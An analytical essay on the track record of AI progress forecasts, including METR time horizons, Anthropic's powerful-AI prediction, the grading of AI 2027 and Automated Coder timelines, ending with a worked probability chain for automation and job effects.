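In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in AI gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. A single result can't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen, but it favours the specialists' forecast by nearly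 four to one (8.6 to 2.3). Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on other tests.

People who work with the data every day also underestimate AI progress. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher predicted the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she writes that the record was about five hours when she made the forecast. A month later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Nobody can score the new forecast properly, because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

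Erdil (2025) suggests in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters make such errors because they tend to assume future AI will be a better version of present AI. In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne argued that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon made that untrue. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

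Erdil makes the same objection to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. In simplified form, AI can affect 20% of tasks, automation is worthwhile for 23% of those, and it lowers their cost by 15%, which raises productivity on them by 17.6%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%

The first two numbers describe the AI of the early 2020s. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were worthwhile for 70% of them, the same formula would give 7.4%. Erdil is right that holding them fixed for ten years is a strong assumption. His argument shows that such a forecast is probably too low, but not when AI will learn the missing tasks. He concedes that present abilities are a better guide over two or three years than over ten.

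METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before surprised specialists again. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected progress this year to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. However, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3.

Some of this surprise was avoidable. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The data were more ambiguous in the spring, when Todd reasonably concluded that it was too early to tell.

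### Where Anthropic's own forecast stands

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's fuller description includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and working alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer.

Greenblatt made Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do AI research with virtually no human help, take over nearly all of a given company's remote scientific work, and automate the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast is wrong if AI is obviously unable to do any of this by the start of July 2027, which is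 seven months away as of early December 2026. Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

He also worked backwards from the forecast to estimate what AI should be able to do at earlier stages if the forecast was right. The closest public evidence is OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks, although these come from a different company.

| Date | What the forecast would require, according to Greenblatt | What happened |
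|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take a day | OpenAI's agents completed 13% of tasks of four to eight hours |
| September 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take many months | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | METR heard in the autumn that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people |

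In a reply to METR reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish repeated METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. At twice the old pace, the remaining seven months would bring what used to be 14 months of progress. With three doublings a year, that is 3.5 doublings, which would raise the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks from 2.2 hours to about 25 hours. AI would still be far from completing projects that take many months, so the forecast will come true only if progress accelerates much more than METR found.

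The best evidence for Anthropic's forecast comes from mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in the field. The proof is written for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and Anthropic has reportedly cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, AI has met one of Amodei's criteria for powerful AI. But his criteria also include writing novels, and the same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, so a system can be better than almost any mathematician and still fall well short of powerful AI.

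Amodei also made a shorter-term forecast, that AI would write 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thinks it did not come true, though he considers the case complicated and the percentage of code written by AI a poor measure. At the time, AI was probably writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but in one set of results employees said it made them only 20–40% faster.

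### How AI 2027 was graded

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and then speeds up research so much that superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario he wrote in 2021 as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

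In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says he and his co-writers accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail. The scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario by how its pace compares with that of real events than by whether every detail comes true.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, rather than in June as predicted.

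The 65% grade depends on how the graders combined their results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders first averaged within each category and then across categories. Their choice is sensible, because computing power matters less for the forecast than what AI can do. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the figure to roughly 70–90%. The increase may not mean that AI sped up relative to the scenario, because the group also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over programming in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which the August grading counts as a clear miss.

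Zvi thinks METR's result at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If we count only what AI contributed, they would be roughly on schedule. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's best guess about AI's share implies that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast by October.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at the length of real tasks AI can complete, which he says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated by a factor of more than 100. A factor of 100 is nearly seven doublings, which would take more than two years if horizons double every four months. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* used METR's scale and warned that real work could differ a lot from it. Whether the scenario looks nearly on time or years too early therefore depends on the measure.

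Other graded forecasts have mixed records too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in a well-known 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It counts three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 marked correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Its 48% success rate at one year is somewhat better than the 38–39% that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts of up to ten years, but the report's publishers chose what to predict and graded the results themselves.

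### Whether the errors follow a pattern

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its effects on work. Greenblatt expected the best models to reach time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success, and three hours at 80%, on METR's tests by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about that level early that year. But his doubts about powerful AI in the same article, which concern real work, look sound so far.

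The pattern has exceptions on both sides. SWE-bench scores were lower than predicted in both *AI 2027* and a survey of forecasters analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The surveyed forecasters predicted 88% for the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project. The same forecasters expected only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Revenue measures how much people use AI, so in this case forecasters underestimated an effect in the real economy.

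Forecasters underestimated AI most on tests that it had only begun to pass, such as MATH in 2021. They overestimated it most when they predicted that it would do a whole job or replace the worker. They did better at forecasting measured trends that were already well under way.

Even this rests on a dozen or so cases that became famous partly because somebody was badly wrong. It supports raising a typical forecast for claim A, that AI can do most computer-based tasks to a professional standard, and lowering one for claim C, that jobs or output visibly change, but we can't use it to work out by how much.

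### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed public forecasts. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

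Part of this change came from new data, which showed time horizons doubling faster than the two had assumed. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the lower requirement takes 1.6 fewer doublings, which at his assumed pace accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half revision. No measurement can yet show whether one year is the right requirement.

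In August, the AI Futures Project added a method that avoids the problem. It starts from the speed-up u that AI gives programmers, where u = 1 means no help, and assumes that the gain, u − 1, grows exponentially. The time until the Automated Coder arrives is then

months = T · log₂((u* − 1) / (u − 1))

Here T is the doubling time of the gain and u* is the speed-up at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, u* = 20 and T = 5 months, which gives 21 months. The table shows how the date, counted from August 2026, changes with other inputs that the project mentions.

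| Speed-up now | Speed-up required | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |

The required speed-up matters surprisingly little, and much less than the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated the present speed-up at a factor of 4 in a survey, while METR's experiment with older models and other developers suggested a factor between 1.04 and 1.2.

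A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from this agreement, but it justifies only a little, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

The project's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both because he thought them overconfident. Lifland had also been more cautious than an earlier model, which pointed to December 2028 for a similar milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for governments or companies slowing it down.

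In March 2025, Erdil estimated the chance of finding an algorithm as good as the human brain's by 2030. He assumed the search could take up to 10^45 computing operations, with each tenfold increase equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If people have used at most 10^30 operations so far, 15 tenfold increases remain. He expected about three by 2030, which gives a 20% chance, and halved this to 10% in case the model is wrong. He thought the true figure was significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

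| Milestone | What it means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 (both April 2026). Halstead: 60% by January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Powerful AI | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for weeks | Anthropic: late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025). Greenblatt: 6% by early 2027 (late 2025) |
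| Fully automated AI research | No human researchers needed | METR researcher: 10% by the end of 2026 (February 2026) |
| Human-level AI | Roughly the abilities of a human brain | Erdil: at least 10% by 2030 (March 2025) |
| Transformative AI | A change as large as the Industrial Revolution | Ajeya Cotra: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 (2020) |

Cotra's figures, from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, are the oldest in the table and predate ChatGPT. Most of the others come from people who specialise in AI risk and who may have entered the field because they expected rapid progress. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, is a useful check on them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (October 2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update the report after nine months. They gave no date for any of these milestones, but thought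 AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

All of these forecasts predate METR's report of 5 November 2026. Zvi says the report persuaded many people to expect faster progress, but he changed his own view only slightly because he already expected it. How far to revise a forecast also depends on the size of the acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with FRI, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is well below threefold, although its range reaches that figure.

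### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some forecasts that seem to contradict each other could both be right. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He welcomed Kokotajlo as now agreeing that AGI was unlikely this decade. Five months later, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. If a company can do without its programmers by then but AI still can't run a law firm, Kokotajlo will have been right about coding and Marcus about AGI.

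None of the milestones in the table matches claim A. An Automated Coder has to handle all of a company's programming. Claim A requires success on only a little more than half of the working hours in a sample, but the sample covers many occupations. AI could therefore pass claim A's test while companies still need programmers, or replace the programmers while still failing at other work, such as floor plans and video.

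Forecasters disagree about more than terminology, including how soon superintelligence would follow once AI takes over programming. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected it to take about one year and Lifland about two. Someone who thinks that the need for experiments or a shortage of data will hold research back would expect a longer delay.

Another concerns very long tasks. The METR researcher who made the January forecast points out that people rarely do a year-long project as a single task. They divide it into tasks of a few weeks, write down what is left and hand parts to colleagues. If AI can do the same, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, and time horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially. She doubts that this will work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Companies are already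 testing this approach with teams of agents, so evidence should come fairly soon.

### A probability estimate for the three claims

No forecaster in the table gives a probability for claims A, B and C, so any estimate has to assume some inputs. Claim A has a deadline at the end of 2028. Claim B, that AI does a quarter of today's office work, and claim C, about visible effects, have until the end of 2029. If C depends on A only through B, the overall probabilities are

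P(B) = P(A) · P(B if A) + (1 − P(A)) · P(B if not A)

P(C) = P(B) · P(C if B) + (1 − P(B)) · P(C if not B)

The first five rows of the table are assumptions, and the last three follow from them.

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: A is true | 40% | 80% |
| Assumed: B is true if A is true | 10% | 40% |
| Assumed: B is true if A is false | 1% | 5% |
| Assumed: C is true if B is true | 40% | 75% |
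| Assumed: C is true if B is false | 5% | 20% |
| Result: A, B and C are all true | 1.6% | 24% |
| Result: B is true | 5% | 33% |
| Result: C is true | 7% | 38% |

The aggressive figure for A is based on the trend in the Remote Labor Index, which passes 50% in early 2027 under a simple extrapolation. That leaves well over a year for delays. The cautious figure allows for work the index leaves out, such as dealing with clients, and for a deliberate slowdown. It is also close to the usual success rate of technology forecasts that give a date.

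For B, AI's share of the work in cognitive occupations (our stand-in for office work) would have to double every 12 months, from about 2.2% in mid-2026 to 25% three and a half years later. The running time of OpenAI's agents has grown much faster than that, but ordinary firms have to reorganise, and no earlier technology gives much reason to expect that they will do so in three years. B also depends on when A happens, because firms would have nearly three years to respond if AI reaches the standard in early 2027 but only one if it does so in December 2028.

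C could fail even if B comes true, because firms may keep their staff or wages may fall instead of employment. C could also come true without B, as it nearly does in Anthropic's substantial scenario, or because exposed occupations shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

To find out which assumption matters most, we can change one at a time and leave the others as they are.

| Assumption changed | C, starting from the cautious 7% | C, starting from the aggressive 38% |
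|---|---|---|
| A is true | 8% | 30% |
| B is true if A is true | 11% | 25% |
| B is true if A is false | 7% | 38% |
| C is true if B is true | 8% | 27% |
| C is true if B is false | 21% | 28% |

For claim B and for the chance that all three claims come true, the most important input is how likely firms are to hand over the work once AI can do it. Raising that probability from 10% to 40% makes all three claims four times as likely to come true, while changing the probability of A only doubles the chance. For claim C, the most important input is how jobs could shrink without large-scale automation if one starts with cautious views, and how quickly firms will act if one starts with aggressive views.

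A better estimate of what AI can do would help less than people suggest in public debate. If we raise the probability of A from 40% to 80% and keep the other cautious inputs, the probability of B rises only from 5% to 8%.

A chain like this can also make a forecast look less likely than it is. To estimate the probability of B given A, we have to imagine a world in which AI already does most computer-based projects as well as a professional. Employers in that world would have seen AI succeed at work they pay for, and their competitors might already be using it. It is easy to picture the firms and AI models of 2026 instead, which could make 40% seem absurd.
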